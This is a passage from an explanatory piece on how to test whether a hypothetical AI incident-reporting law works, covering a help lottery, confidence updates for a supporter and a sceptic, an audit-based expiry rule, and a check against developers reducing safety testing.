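The number of reports would be a poor measure, because it rises both when developers become more honest and when their models become more dangerous. The office warns everyone at once, but it has too few engineers to help every company immediately, so it draws lots to decide who gets help first. This lottery tests the prediction that help speeds up repairs, but not whether the warnings do.

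The supporter starts out 40% confident that the law will work, and the sceptic 10%. If the three results are independent once we know whether the law works, their confidence at the end of 2030 would be:

| Result | Supporter | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| All three predictions come true | 94% | 71% |
| Only the reporting prediction comes true | 23% | 5% |
| None comes true | 3% | Under 1% |

Under the stopping rule, the national audit office, which doesn't run the scheme, publishes its verdict within three months of each date. If developers miss the reporting target, the incident office has a year to improve enforcement. If the help also makes too little difference by the end of 2029, the law expires on 30 June 2030 unless the legislature renews it. In that case, even the supporter would be only about 6% confident that the law works.

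Developers could meet the reporting target by testing their models less and so finding fewer incidents. The auditors therefore also track the hours of safety testing per model, and a fall of more than 25% triggers an immediate review of the penalties. A legislature that values the reports for other reasons, such as teaching officials about AI, could choose a more lenient expiry rule, but it should do so before the first report arrives.
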